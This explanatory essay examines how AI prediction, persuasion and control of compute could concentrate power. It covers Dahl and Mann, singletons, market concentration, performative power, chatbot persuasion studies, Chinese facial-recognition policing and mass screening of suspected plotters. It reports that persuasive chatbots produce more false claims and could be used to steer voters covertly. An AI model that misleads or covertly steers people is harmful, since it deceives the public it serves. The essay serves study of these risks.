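# How AI prediction and control of infrastructure could concentrate power, and whether several centres of power are safer than one

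## What it means for power to concentrate

Governments and companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast what people will do, and use the forecasts to choose which tax returns to audit, which neighbourhoods to patrol, and which posts and advertisements each person sees. The most capable systems run on specialised chips in large data centres, which need a lot of electricity and fast communication links. A few firms and states control much of this equipment. The fear is that one actor or a small coalition could use these systems and supplies to direct other people's lives, and that nobody else could stop it. This fear concerns people who use AI that obeys them. It is distinct from the better-known fear that AI systems might pursue aims of their own, although the two partly overlap.

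Researchers disagree about both the danger of concentrated power and the remedy. Rival holders of power can check one another, but they can also race, fight or collude, and some writers conclude that a single well-governed authority would be safer. Much of this disagreement depends on what "power" and "concentration" mean.

### Power to do things and power over people

The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), started from a street corner. A bystander who "commands" drivers to keep to the right, where they keep to the right anyway, has no power over them. A police officer who waves the same drivers into a side street does, because they would otherwise have gone straight on. For Dahl, then, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not have done anyway. Dahl measured the amount as a difference between two probabilities:

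$$M = P(\text{B does } x \mid \text{A acts}) - P(\text{B does } x \mid \text{A does not act})$$

Suppose a student has a 1 per cent chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If the professor politely asks the student to read it, the chance stays at 1 per cent, so *M* is zero. If the professor threatens to fail the student, the chance rises to 99 per cent, so *M* is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. By this measure, a company that correctly forecasts what someone will buy exercises power only when its own action changes the purchase.

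Dahl also separated the *base* of power, meaning the resources an actor can draw on, from the responses the actor obtains. Comparing who has more chips, money or warheads compares bases, and is evidence about power only if those bases produce responses. Dahl doubted that any single scale could rank even the responses. A professor can get nearly all of ten students to sit a Friday exam, and the New Haven police can stop about half the students who park near the professor's office from overstaying. Dahl thought any way of deciding which of the two is more powerful would be arbitrary.

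In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) applies Dahl's idea of power as a relation between people, or "power over", to AI and distinguishes it from "power to", which is ability. Someone who cannot draw gains power to when an image generator lets them produce a good illustration, and the main question about this kind of power is how it is distributed. AI can be used to exercise power over people in several ways. A system can help or hurt someone directly, as when it informs a decision on a loan or on detention before trial. It can change a person's options, as when software makes copying a file impossible. It can also influence a person's beliefs and desires by selecting what they read.

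Lazar judges how much such power matters by how large and robust its effects on a person are, how much of that person's life it reaches, and how many people are subject to it. Power over enough people can matter even if it is weak by the other measures. For example, in an evenly divided electorate, an actor able to shift each voter's chance of backing a candidate by a fraction of a per cent has almost no power over any one voter but may still decide the election.

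The power to do things often becomes power over other people. An actor with a large AI workforce can do more, and it gains power over others once they depend on what it does and have no way to refuse.

### Reaching into a society

In *The autonomous power of the state*, the sociologist Michael Mann (1984) distinguishes two kinds of state power. *Despotic power* is what a ruling elite can do without routine negotiation with the rest of society. *Infrastructural power* is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions across its whole territory. Kings who could execute anyone at court often could not collect taxes in remote parts of their kingdoms. Modern democracies have little despotic power but a great deal of infrastructural power. They can tax income at source, which no state could do before about 1850. They can also immediately recall stored information about everyone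 and enforce a decision almost anywhere within the day. Because the two kinds of power vary independently, Mann identifies four types of state.

| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal (medieval European states) | Bureaucratic (present-day capitalist democracies) |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial (Rome, Assyria, Persia) | Authoritarian (Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, roughly) |

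The word "roughly" is needed because Mann suspected that both dictatorships gave up some reach to gain despotic freedom. Neither mobilised its society for the Second World War as fully as Britain did.

Mann argues that infrastructural power has grown over the long run, while despotic power has fluctuated without a lasting trend. He attributes the growth to a central division of labour, literacy, coinage and standard measures, and faster transport and communication. None of these techniques inherently belongs to the state, and firms and associations use them too. The concept therefore also suits a company that runs a payment network or a cloud service, though Mann was writing about states.

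Prediction and automation look like additions to that list of techniques. Whether they make anyone a despot depends on who controls the state or firm that uses them, but Mann's two dimensions are less independent than the table suggests. Mann expected that more infrastructural power would make despotic treatment of individuals and marginal groups more likely, even in a democracy. *Mann, war, and cyberspace* adds that infrastructural power can serve despotic ends, especially in wartime, but that firms and citizens can also use the channels through which a state reaches them to contest what it is doing.

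### One centre, several, or many under shared rules

A *centre of power* is an actor, such as a state, firm or coalition, that can decide and act without another's permission. A world is *unipolar* if one centre can overrule all the others combined. It is *multipolar* if several centres have comparable power and none can overrule the rest. A *polycentric* order has many centres that decide independently but under shared rules.

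The Mediterranean region was unipolar in the first century AD because Rome could overrule all of its cities and client kings, even if they had combined. Europe in July 1914 was multipolar because its great powers were broadly similar in strength and answered to no common authority. Within weeks, most of them were at war. The European Union is polycentric. It also has several centres of power, since its member states set most of their own taxes and run their own police, but they do so under treaties that a common court enforces. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied polycentric arrangements in local government.

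Under this strict definition the modern world has never been unipolar, not even after the Soviet collapse, because the United States could not overrule a state with a working nuclear arsenal. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes the same distinction for AI. A state with AI-enabled cyberweapons and drones might reach "subnuclear dominance", subduing many adversaries while nuclear deterrence still held. The world would become unipolar only under a "strategic monopoly", which would also upset the nuclear balance and leave rivals subject to its holder's will.

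In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a *singleton* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency could prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and could control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. The term is deliberately broad and covers a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or even a moral code that everyone had reason to follow and enforce. A singleton could also leave great freedom to the many independent agents inside it, so a world order can have one centre of power at the top and several below it.

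According to Bostrom, all singletons would be able to solve global coordination problems such as arms races. A badly run state today may lose people to emigration, fall behind its competitors or copy a neighbour that does better. A bad singleton would face none of these corrections, because it would have no rivals or neighbours outside it. Bostrom nonetheless thought it more likely than not that one would eventually form.

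One route to concentrated power is a *decisive strategic advantage*, which Bostrom defined as a lead, technological or otherwise, large enough for complete world domination. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes it as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely, and says it is deeply uncertain whether such an advantage is technically possible. Its holder might decline to use it. The advantage also depends on how far behind rivals are. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that very advanced AI might give such an advantage over rivals with today's systems but not over rivals only slightly behind.

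History has no clear example of a small group seizing dominant power. Participants in *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, proposed two candidates. One was the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires by a few hundred men, though others replied that the conquest depended heavily on smallpox and large numbers of local allies. The other was the brief American monopoly on atomic bombs. A sceptic answered that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of vast territory and most of its industry in 1941 and 1942, and would not have collapsed after losing a few cities. KatjaGrace, who ran the group, made what seems the more useful point that the United States was already a large fraction of the world, so even a successful atomic bid for dominance would not show that a small group could do the same.

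### Counting firms, and what the count leaves out

Economists have a standard measure of concentration for markets, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). To compute it, take each firm's market share in per cent, square it, and add up the squares:

$$\text{HHI} = s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots + s_n^2$$

If three firms have market shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, squaring the shares and adding them gives an index of 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the biggest firm here has half the market but contributes about two-thirds of the index. A market of *n* equal firms scores 10,000/*n*, so dividing 10,000 by the index gives the equivalent number of equal firms, in this case about 2.6. The scale runs from near zero, for very many small firms, to 10,000 for a single firm. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024), the American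 competition agencies generally regard a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated and one between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated. In a highly concentrated market, they presume that a merger that adds more than 100 points is likely to enhance market power.

In Dahl's terms, the HHI describes only part of a base of power. If one investor controls both the 30 per cent firm and the 20 per cent firm, which a list of company names would not show, the market has two equal centres and the index should be 5,000.

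Shared suppliers raise a similar problem. Ten AI developers of equal size would score a reassuring 1,000 even if they all bought their chips from one company and rented their computers from another. The actual market is close to this. Stead and Hobbs report in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that Nvidia took 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

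Market share also does not show who gives the orders inside a firm. Two companies may have the same market share even though the directors can dismiss the chief executive at one and the founder can dismiss the directors at the other.

Power can concentrate between states, between firms, or within one organisation, and a change at one level need not match a change at another. Between states and between firms, power is still fairly dispersed: 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP and no company earns as much as 1 per cent. Within organisations, the need for staff has limited leaders' power. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and Amazon needs about 1.5 million, and leaders have to persuade that many people that the work is at least acceptable. If AI systems replaced most of them, control of the organisation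 could narrow to a handful of people even if market shares did not change. Remedies can also shift power between levels. 80,000 Hours concedes that closer government oversight of AI companies might make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so.

### When concentration counts as extreme

Ordinary monopolies and dictatorships already concentrate power, so recent writers have tried to define a worse form of concentration. 80,000 Hours defines it as a small number of people making all the important decisions about the future. Even a coup against the most powerful government would not meet this definition, because no single institution makes all those decisions today.

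Stead and Hobbs build on the sociologist Max Weber's definition of power as the probability of carrying out one's will despite resistance. They set three conditions for extreme concentration of power. AI must enable a single actor or small group to acquire power, whether economic, political, military or over what people believe. The actor or group must use that power to severely disempower a majority of people. The result must also become entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Entrenchment is the main difference between the extreme case and familiar ones, since past rulers died, depended on generals and officials who could turn on them, and faced rivals abroad. It is also the hardest condition to observe in advance. Once it is met, it is too late to prevent the catastrophe, so in practice the first two conditions have to serve as the warning signs.

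*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 AI risks, conducted between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. Power centralisation ranked fourth for expected severity, with a mean of 3.47 on a five-point scale. The experts gave it an 18.0 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if current practices continued (95 per cent confidence interval 12.1 to 24.8), and 11 per cent if governments and companies took pragmatic, cost-effective measures. When asked to pick their three greatest concerns, 23.5 per cent of the experts included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 per cent.

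The rank means little, since three risks tied for first at 3.49. The 18 per cent is not the probability of anything Stead and Hobbs would call extreme, because the description that the experts rated combined concentrated power with "increased societal inequality", and a catastrophe could be a financial loss above $100 billion, a million deaths or "authoritarian lock-in". Only people who claimed expertise in a risk rated its severity, so at most 80 of the 272 did so for power centralisation, and people who specialise in a danger may well be those most worried by it. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that domain experts tend to put higher odds on extreme outcomes than practised forecasters do. They also list power centralisation among the risks on which their panel disagreed more, because there is no historical record on which to base an estimate.

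## How predicting people becomes steering them

A correct forecast alone gives a company no power in Dahl's sense, but companies usually forecast in order to act. A video site that expects a viewer to like a clip puts it at the top of the page, which makes the viewer more likely to watch it. When a forecast changes the outcome it predicts, computer scientists call it *performative prediction*. *Steering* means changing what people do rather than forecasting what they would have done anyway.

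### Forecasts that change their own target

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could reliably forecast an economy in public, because people would act on any forecast they trusted and so change the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes the same problem in machine learning. A forecast can make itself come true, as the video site's does, or make itself wrong. If a navigation app tells drivers that a road will be quiet, they take that road and it becomes busy.

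A public forecast can still come true. Suppose a traffic service forecasts that a share *ŷ* of drivers will take a bridge, and that the share who take it after hearing this is

$$R(\hat{y}) = 0.8 - 0.6\hat{y}$$

If drivers hear a forecast that 20% of them will use a bridge, they expect it to be quiet and 68% turn up, but if the forecast is 50%, exactly 50% turn up. Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon proved in the 1950s that at least one such self-fulfilling forecast exists whenever people's response varies continuously with the forecast, without sudden jumps. There can also be several. If people join a protest only when they expect a crowd, a forecast of a few hundred and a forecast of a hundred thousand might each come true, and a forecaster whom everyone trusted could choose between them. A forecaster with an excellent record of accuracy may therefore still be influencing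 what people do.

For a platform that runs a predictive model, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the error into two parts:

$$\text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)) = \underbrace{\text{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi))}_{\text{learning}} + \underbrace{\text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)) - \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi))}_{\text{steering}}$$

Here *φ* is the model the platform runs today and *θ* is one it might run instead. *D(φ)* and *D(θ)* are the data people generate under each, and Risk is a model's average error on a set of data. The platform can reduce its error by learning, which means fitting today's behaviour better. It can also steer, by choosing a model that moves people towards more predictable behaviour. A video site might steer by rewarding creators who post the same kind of clip every week. If the platform wants revenue rather than accuracy, steering means moving people towards behaviour that makes it money.

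Ordinary retraining updates a model to fit people's behaviour without deliberately steering them. Under suitable conditions, it settles on a *stable* model, one that fits the data it generates so well that further retraining would not change it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken this to an echo chamber. To steer people deliberately, a platform has to learn how they would respond to models it has not yet adopted, which it can do by showing different users different versions of a page.

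### How much a platform can steer

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a firm's performative power as the largest average change in people's behaviour that the firm can cause by changing its algorithm:

$$P = \sup_{f \in F} \frac{1}{|U|} \sum_{u \in U} \mathbb{E}\left[\text{dist}\big(z(u), z_f(u)\big)\right]$$

In the formula, let *u* be one viewer of a video site and *z(u)* what that viewer does now, say watch 20 minutes of political video a day. Let *f* be a possible change to the algorithm and *z<sub>f</sub>(u)* what the same viewer would do after it, say watch 14 minutes. The function *dist* gives the distance between the two, here 6 minutes. The symbol 𝔼 averages over chance, since behaviour varies from day to day. The sum divided by |*U*|, the number of people in the group *U*, is the average distance across all viewers. The term *sup* gives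 the largest average that any change in *F*, the set of changes open to the firm, could produce.

*P* is based on distances, so opposite effects do not cancel out. If a change made half the viewers watch ten more minutes and the other half ten fewer, total viewing would stay the same, but *P* would be at least ten.

The definition extends Dahl's comparison of what B does with and without A's action to a whole population. But *P* measures what a firm could do, whether or not it does it. An experiment that tests one change gives only a minimum for *P*, because the firm may have a more effective change available. *P* also depends on which behaviour an investigator measures, so a platform has no single *P*. Hardt and colleagues stress that a high *P* is not the same as harm. For example, a navigation app that clears a jam by spreading cars over three roads has a lot of performative power.

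Their first result limits what a firm can gain from steering:

$$\text{error from learning alone} - \text{error from the best steering} \le 4LP$$

*L* is the most that the firm's error can change when a person's behaviour moves by one unit of distance, and the result holds only if such a limit exists. Steering can reduce the error by at most 4*LP*, which is 0.4 if *L* is 0.02 per minute and *P*, the firm's performative power, is 5 minutes. Behaviour under any available model lies within *P* of present behaviour, so behaviour under two different models can differ by up to 2*P*. The factor is 4 because the proof uses that margin twice, once for the learned model and once for the steering model. A firm with very little performative power therefore has almost no reason to steer. A firm with a lot of it may also have no reason to steer, if no behaviour it can bring about suits it better.

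The next result concerns a monopolist, in a model where people change themselves to win a favourable decision. A creator, for instance, might make longer videos so that a site will recommend them. Suppose a recommendation is worth £100 a month to the creator, who could earn £70 elsewhere. The surplus is £30, and a rational creator will spend no more than that on pleasing the algorithm. Hardt and colleagues write the surplus as Δ*γ* and prove that

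$$P \le 2K\,\Delta\gamma$$

where *K* is the most change that one unit of spending can buy. (They call this *L* too, but it is a different constant.) The 2 is there because the creator may already have spent £30 going one way, and the site could then draw them £30 the other way. If the outside option improves to £100, the monopolist's power is zero.

A monopolist that must apply one rule to everybody usually can't change people's behaviour as much as they would be willing to change it. Some creators already meet the rule, others are too far from meeting it to try, and only those near the threshold adapt. With a separate rule for each person, the firm can set each threshold as high as that person is willing to reach, which gives it the greatest power that people's willingness to adapt allows.

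### What competition does, and when it fails

Hardt and colleagues show that two firms can be enough to reduce performative power to zero if they offer perfect substitutes and people always pick the better deal. Each firm sets a threshold for acceptance and will not run at a loss. If one firm's threshold is higher than it needs to be to avoid a loss, the other can attract its users with a lower one, so both end up at the lowest threshold that avoids a loss. Neither can then make anyone adapt further, because people would go to the other firm. In the same way, two shops selling an identical product can drive its price down to cost. The proof covers only a one-dimensional decision in which both firms have settled on the same threshold.

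The result changes if people do not switch firms. Hardt and colleagues also describe a "mixture economy", in which users divide evenly among the firms at random. If a monopolist would have a performative power of 0.4, each of four equal firms has 0.4 / 4 = 0.1, because a change by one firm reaches only a quarter of the people. If the four collude and change their algorithms together, together they have the monopolist's 0.4. Common ownership could lead them to do this without an explicit agreement.

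Even without collusion, each firm can still move its own users by 0.4, as much as the monopolist could. The 0.1 is lower only because it is an average over the whole population, including the three-quarters who never use that firm. Dividing users among several firms reduces the number of people each firm can steer, but it is users' ability to leave that limits how far a firm can push each of them.

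Real platforms are usually somewhere between these two models. People who leave a social network lose their contacts, and people who leave an assistant may lose a history that makes it useful. Many people never compare services and stay with whatever came on their phone. Hardt and colleagues mention the tendency to use only one service, along with addiction and the effects of framing. Rivals may also have the same incentives. If every video site earns money from advertising, they all gain from longer viewing, and a user who dislikes being kept watching may find no better alternative.

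### Moving a search result down one place

In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured performative power on real search engines without the companies' help. They built a browser extension called Powermeter, which 85 volunteers installed. Each time a volunteer searched, the extension briefly hid the page, applied a randomly chosen arrangement and then showed the results. One arrangement left the page unchanged. Others swapped two of the top three results, or hid advertisements and shopping boxes. This took about 40 milliseconds, too short for people to notice. Between September 2023 and January 2024, the extension recorded about 57,000 queries, nearly all of them on Google.

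Moving Google's top result down one place reduced its clicks by 42 per cent on average. The detailed results show a slightly larger loss, with its share of clicks falling from 43 to 24 per cent. Moving it down two places reduced its share by 27 percentage points, so if *z(u)* records whether a searcher clicks that result, Google's performative power is at least 0.27. When the page also showed advertisements and shopping boxes, the combined loss of clicks reached 66 per cent, but only about 3 per cent of searches brought up a shopping box.

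The experiment is relevant to a 2017 case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for demoting rival price-comparison sites and giving its own service a prominent box. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues estimate how much traffic such conduct could divert from a rival. Suppose 80 per cent of the rival's visitors come from Google, and 70 per cent of those arrive when the site is among the top two results. If the change diverts about 53 per cent of these clicks, Google can redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or roughly 30 per cent, of the site's traffic. The Commission found that up to 82 per cent of visits to such sites came through Google, but the 70 per cent is an assumption.

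The volunteers were people the researchers knew or contacted by email, so they do not represent the public. The basic effect is probably not limited to them, because the Commission had reported a similar loss in Britain for a drop of two places.

Clicks do not reveal beliefs or votes. A searcher who wants a pancake recipe may be equally happy with the first or second result, so swapping the two can matter greatly to the websites while hardly affecting the searcher. There is some sign of this in Powermeter's data, where position had a larger effect for queries with more candidate results. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues suspect this is because those results differ less in relevance. A search engine may therefore have the most influence over choices that people care about least, and its effect on a business's income may be a poor guide to its effect on how people vote.

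### Steering by conversation

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, has run some of the largest experiments that directly measure how chatbots change people's opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults discussed politics with 19 language models, on 707 issues in all. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with a model instructed to change their mind, and then rated the statement again. On average, the conversations moved opinion 9.4 points relative to a control group. For one model, GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained a month later.

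Small models can be made persuasive too, so the technique may not stay with the few companies that have the largest ones. Ten times as much computing in training added only about 1.6 points to a model's persuasive effect, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that actors with private access to such training methods could use them to concentrate power further. But they also made a small open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, more persuasive by having a second model choose the most promising of at least 12 draft replies at each turn. Its effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A large company's lasting advantage in persuasion may therefore be its audience rather than its technique.

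Giving the models personal information about participants added just 0.43 points. This is consistent with the theorem on personalisation, which concerns tailoring rewards to what each person will do to earn them, rather than tailoring arguments. Tailored arguments seem to matter much less than the number of factual claims in a conversation. More claims also tended to mean more false ones. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue using information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent.

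The same ability to produce claims quickly gives AI an edge over skilled people. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) paid 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, to prepare and compete. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models produced 294 words almost instantly. When the AI was limited to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The debates were all in text, where speed matters most.

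People who report a changed opinion on a slider may not act on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 people to consider signing real petitions with their names and email addresses. Conversations with a chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing rose mainly among those who already did. This suggests that chatbots may be more useful for mobilising supporters than for converting opponents, at least when the action takes as little effort as signing a petition.

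The direction of the influence depends on who writes the model's instructions. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked language models to argue for or against conspiracy theories in experiments with 3,996 Americans. The models could substantially raise or lower belief in the theories. Telling them to give only accurate information greatly reduced their ability to promote conspiracies, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. These safeguards protect users from outsiders who misuse a model, but the company that operates the model could remove them.

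### Believing that a machine already knows

A prediction can change people's behaviour even when nobody tries to persuade them or changes their options. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested this on 1,305 people with a version of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory. Box A held one dollar. Box B held three dollars if an "AI system" had predicted that the participant would take only box B, and nothing if it had predicted they would take both. Participants knew their choice could no longer affect the contents, so taking both boxes always paid a dollar more than taking only box B.

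In the first study, 41 of 100 people gave up the sure dollar when they thought an AI had made a prediction, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel decided the contents. In the second, 42 to 45 per cent gave it up with AI and 15 per cent without. Across both studies, the supposed AI prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39. No AI had predicted anything, so the effect came entirely from what people believed.

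Leaving the dollar can be reasonable for someone who trusts the predictor, since people who take only box B usually find it full, though philosophers still argue over whether that reasoning is sound. But these participants had no evidence that the predictor was any good. In a repeated version, the supposed AI made the same prediction every time, yet its accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent over five rounds. The rise came from people adapting to the prediction, although an observer who saw only the success rate would have thought the machine was learning.

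The effect also appears when a human makes the prediction. In hypothetical situations such as a job interview, 36.6 per cent of choices followed the same pattern when a human expert had made the prediction, 26.7 per cent when an AI had, and 10.6 per cent when nobody had. A firm or government with a reputation for foresight might therefore influence people even if it doesn't forecast well, though small sums and imagined job interviews are weak evidence about more important decisions.

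### A billion users and little attention

AI assistants can talk to a large part of humanity, which no debating champion or canvasser can do. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, and according to PPC Land, Alphabet said in October 2026 that Google's Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users. If a nine-minute conversation with any of these assistants could move opinion by nine points, the companies that run them would have extraordinary political power.

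That calculation assumes that users would sit through the argument. The AI Security Institute paid people to take part in its experiments, and its researchers acknowledge that few may choose such conversations in ordinary life. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested a more realistic approach on 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Two other groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. The stealth chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36. On a yes-or-no version of the question, these effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points.

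Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy. That seems right for most purposes, but a one-point effect matters when a single company can apply it to a whole country. Suppose 40 million people vote, half of them use the same assistant, and the effect on votes equals the effect on Kalla's policy question. Then 200,000 people would change sides, and the margin between two candidates would move by one percentage point, enough to decide a close election. The real effect on votes would likely be smaller, because party loyalties are probably firmer than views on one economic policy, and opposing campaigns would keep making their case.

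Nobody has shown that anything like this has happened. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence that the persuasive power measured in studies has carried over into the real world. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) lists reports of extremists using AI to recruit and of influence operations using it to write in many languages, but notes that these examples don't establish how effective the influence was. A one-point shift would also be hard to detect among everything else that affects an election.

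Competition between assistants protects users less from covert persuasion than from open persuasion, although the covert method was by far the weaker of the two in Kalla's experiment. An assistant that lectured people about politics would annoy them, and they could switch to another, much as the two-firm model predicts. If they did not notice the persuasion, they would not have that reason to switch.

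## What governments gain from better prediction

Governments can use forecasts to change what people see on a screen, as companies do, but they can also use them to arrest people. A government might use better predictions to stop opponents from organising, to run an economy or a bureaucracy from the centre, or to anticipate events and the moves of rival states. The best evidence on the first of these uses comes from China.

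### Facial recognition and protest

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked whether unrest leads Chinese police to buy facial-recognition AI, whether the AI reduces later unrest, and whether the purchases help Chinese AI firms innovate. They measured unrest with GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports, and found 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They searched almost three million government contracts for purchases from 7,837 facial-recognition firms. Police and other public-security bodies made about 28,000 of those purchases. One city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

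Police bought more AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below the province) rose by one standard deviation, or about 18 events in a quarter, AI contracts rose by roughly 0.7 in the next quarter (about 0.2 standard deviations), compared with an average of 1.7. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it rather than anticipating it.

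A booming city might have both more protests and more money for technology, so Beraja and colleagues also used the weather to isolate the effect of unrest. A thunderstorm can affect whether people protest but is unlikely to affect police purchases in any other way. An algorithm chose the best predictors of local unrest from 18 weather measures and their combinations, allowing the weather to have a stronger effect on days when unrest also broke out elsewhere in China. Unrest predicted this way raised AI purchases by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

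Finding out whether the AI worked was harder, because police bought it where they expected trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared how much weather suited to protest increased unrest in places with more police AI and in places with less. An extra standard deviation of police AI reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter. Where police had also bought more high-resolution cameras, the reduction was at least half, but cameras alone made no detectable difference. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other bodies outside public security had no clear effect either, which makes it less likely that the calmer places were simply better governed.

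The estimated reduction of a quarter is imprecise. Its standard error is about half its size, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no reduction to a halving. The weather was close to random, but the amount of AI each police force owned was not, so some other difference between places could explain part of the result. Censorship could also distort a count based on news reports, although the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity.

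These results are evidence about identifying people more than about predicting what they will do. Police can use facial recognition to find out who attended a protest, and people who expect to be recognised may stay at home, even if nobody could have predicted that they would go. In MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, Beraja describes the technology as "effective in chilling unrest", which fits deterrence better than prediction.

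The purchases also helped the firms. A police contract gives a firm revenue and access to government data, which it can use to develop other products. In the two years after a first police contract that followed local unrest, firms produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49 per cent. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers. The effect was larger than for firms whose first contract came from a non-police body in a prefecture with similar unrest. The police contracts also roughly tripled the chance that a firm would begin to export.

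Repression may therefore help pay for better AI, which makes repression easier. Beraja and colleagues do not conclude that China's stability rests mainly on AI, or that its success in AI comes mainly from repression. Most of the new products were small advances, and the study does not show whether work on facial recognition drew effort away from other fields. Its data on unrest end in 2020, before today's language models, which can read messages and case files and also match faces.

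### Looking for a thousand plotters

Picking out the few people who are planning something is harder than recognising a crowd. Suppose that 1,000 people in a country of 100 million are plotting against the government, and that a test correctly flags 99 per cent of plotters (its *sensitivity*) and correctly clears 99 per cent of everyone else (its *specificity*). It flags 990 plotters. It also flags 1 per cent of the other 99,999,000 people, or 999,990. The chance that a flagged person is a plotter is

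$$\frac{990}{990 + 999{,}990} \approx 0.001$$

or about one in a thousand. The test is good, but plotters are so rare that its few mistakes about innocent people greatly outnumber its successes. This is the *base-rate problem*.

Automation could make mass screening practical even when it flags a million suspects. Mass screening is usually considered useless because no police force could investigate that many people. At ten hours each, the work would occupy more than 5,000 officers for a year. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes a commercial AI that researched a difficult question for five minutes, cited 212 sources and cost $8. At that price per file, a government could review all one million suspects for about $8 million, then review the remaining suspects again. The list would shrink quickly if each further review were as accurate as the first test and made independent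 mistakes.

| Tests passed through | Plotters still flagged | Innocent people still flagged | Share who are plotters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 990 | 999,990 | 0.1% |
| Two | 980 | 10,000 | 8.9% |
| Three | 970 | 100 | 90.7% |

It is doubtful that the tests are independent, because some innocent people will keep looking like plotters, such as journalists who interview dissidents, lawyers who defend them and cousins who telephone them. If 50,000 of the million are like this and every test flags them, about 50,100 innocent people remain after three rounds and fewer than 2 per cent of the suspects are plotters. Reviewing the same data again would not help, so the government would need a different kind of evidence, such as from a search or an informer. It would also struggle to confirm that the 99 per cent figure was right, because it would have so few known plotters to test the system on.

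Easy follow-up makes errors less of a burden on the state, but not on the people it wrongly suspects. A government that has to persuade a court needs an accurate list, while one that can cancel a million passports without explanation may settle for the cruder first list. Even that list can deter people, however many innocent people it flags. In this example, joining a plot raises a person's chance of being flagged from 1 per cent to 99 per cent, which is a strong reason not to join. Inaccurate prediction therefore limits a government bound by law much more than one that is not.

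### What the centre cannot see

Central control is also limited by what planners can know. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the facts needed to run an economy are always scattered among many people. One person might know, for instance, that a particular ship is about to sail half empty. Much of this knowledge is soon out of date, and nobody writes it down. Prices let people act on it without anyone having to collect it. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without needing to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for it. A planner without prices would have to learn all this and work out the consequences before the facts changed.

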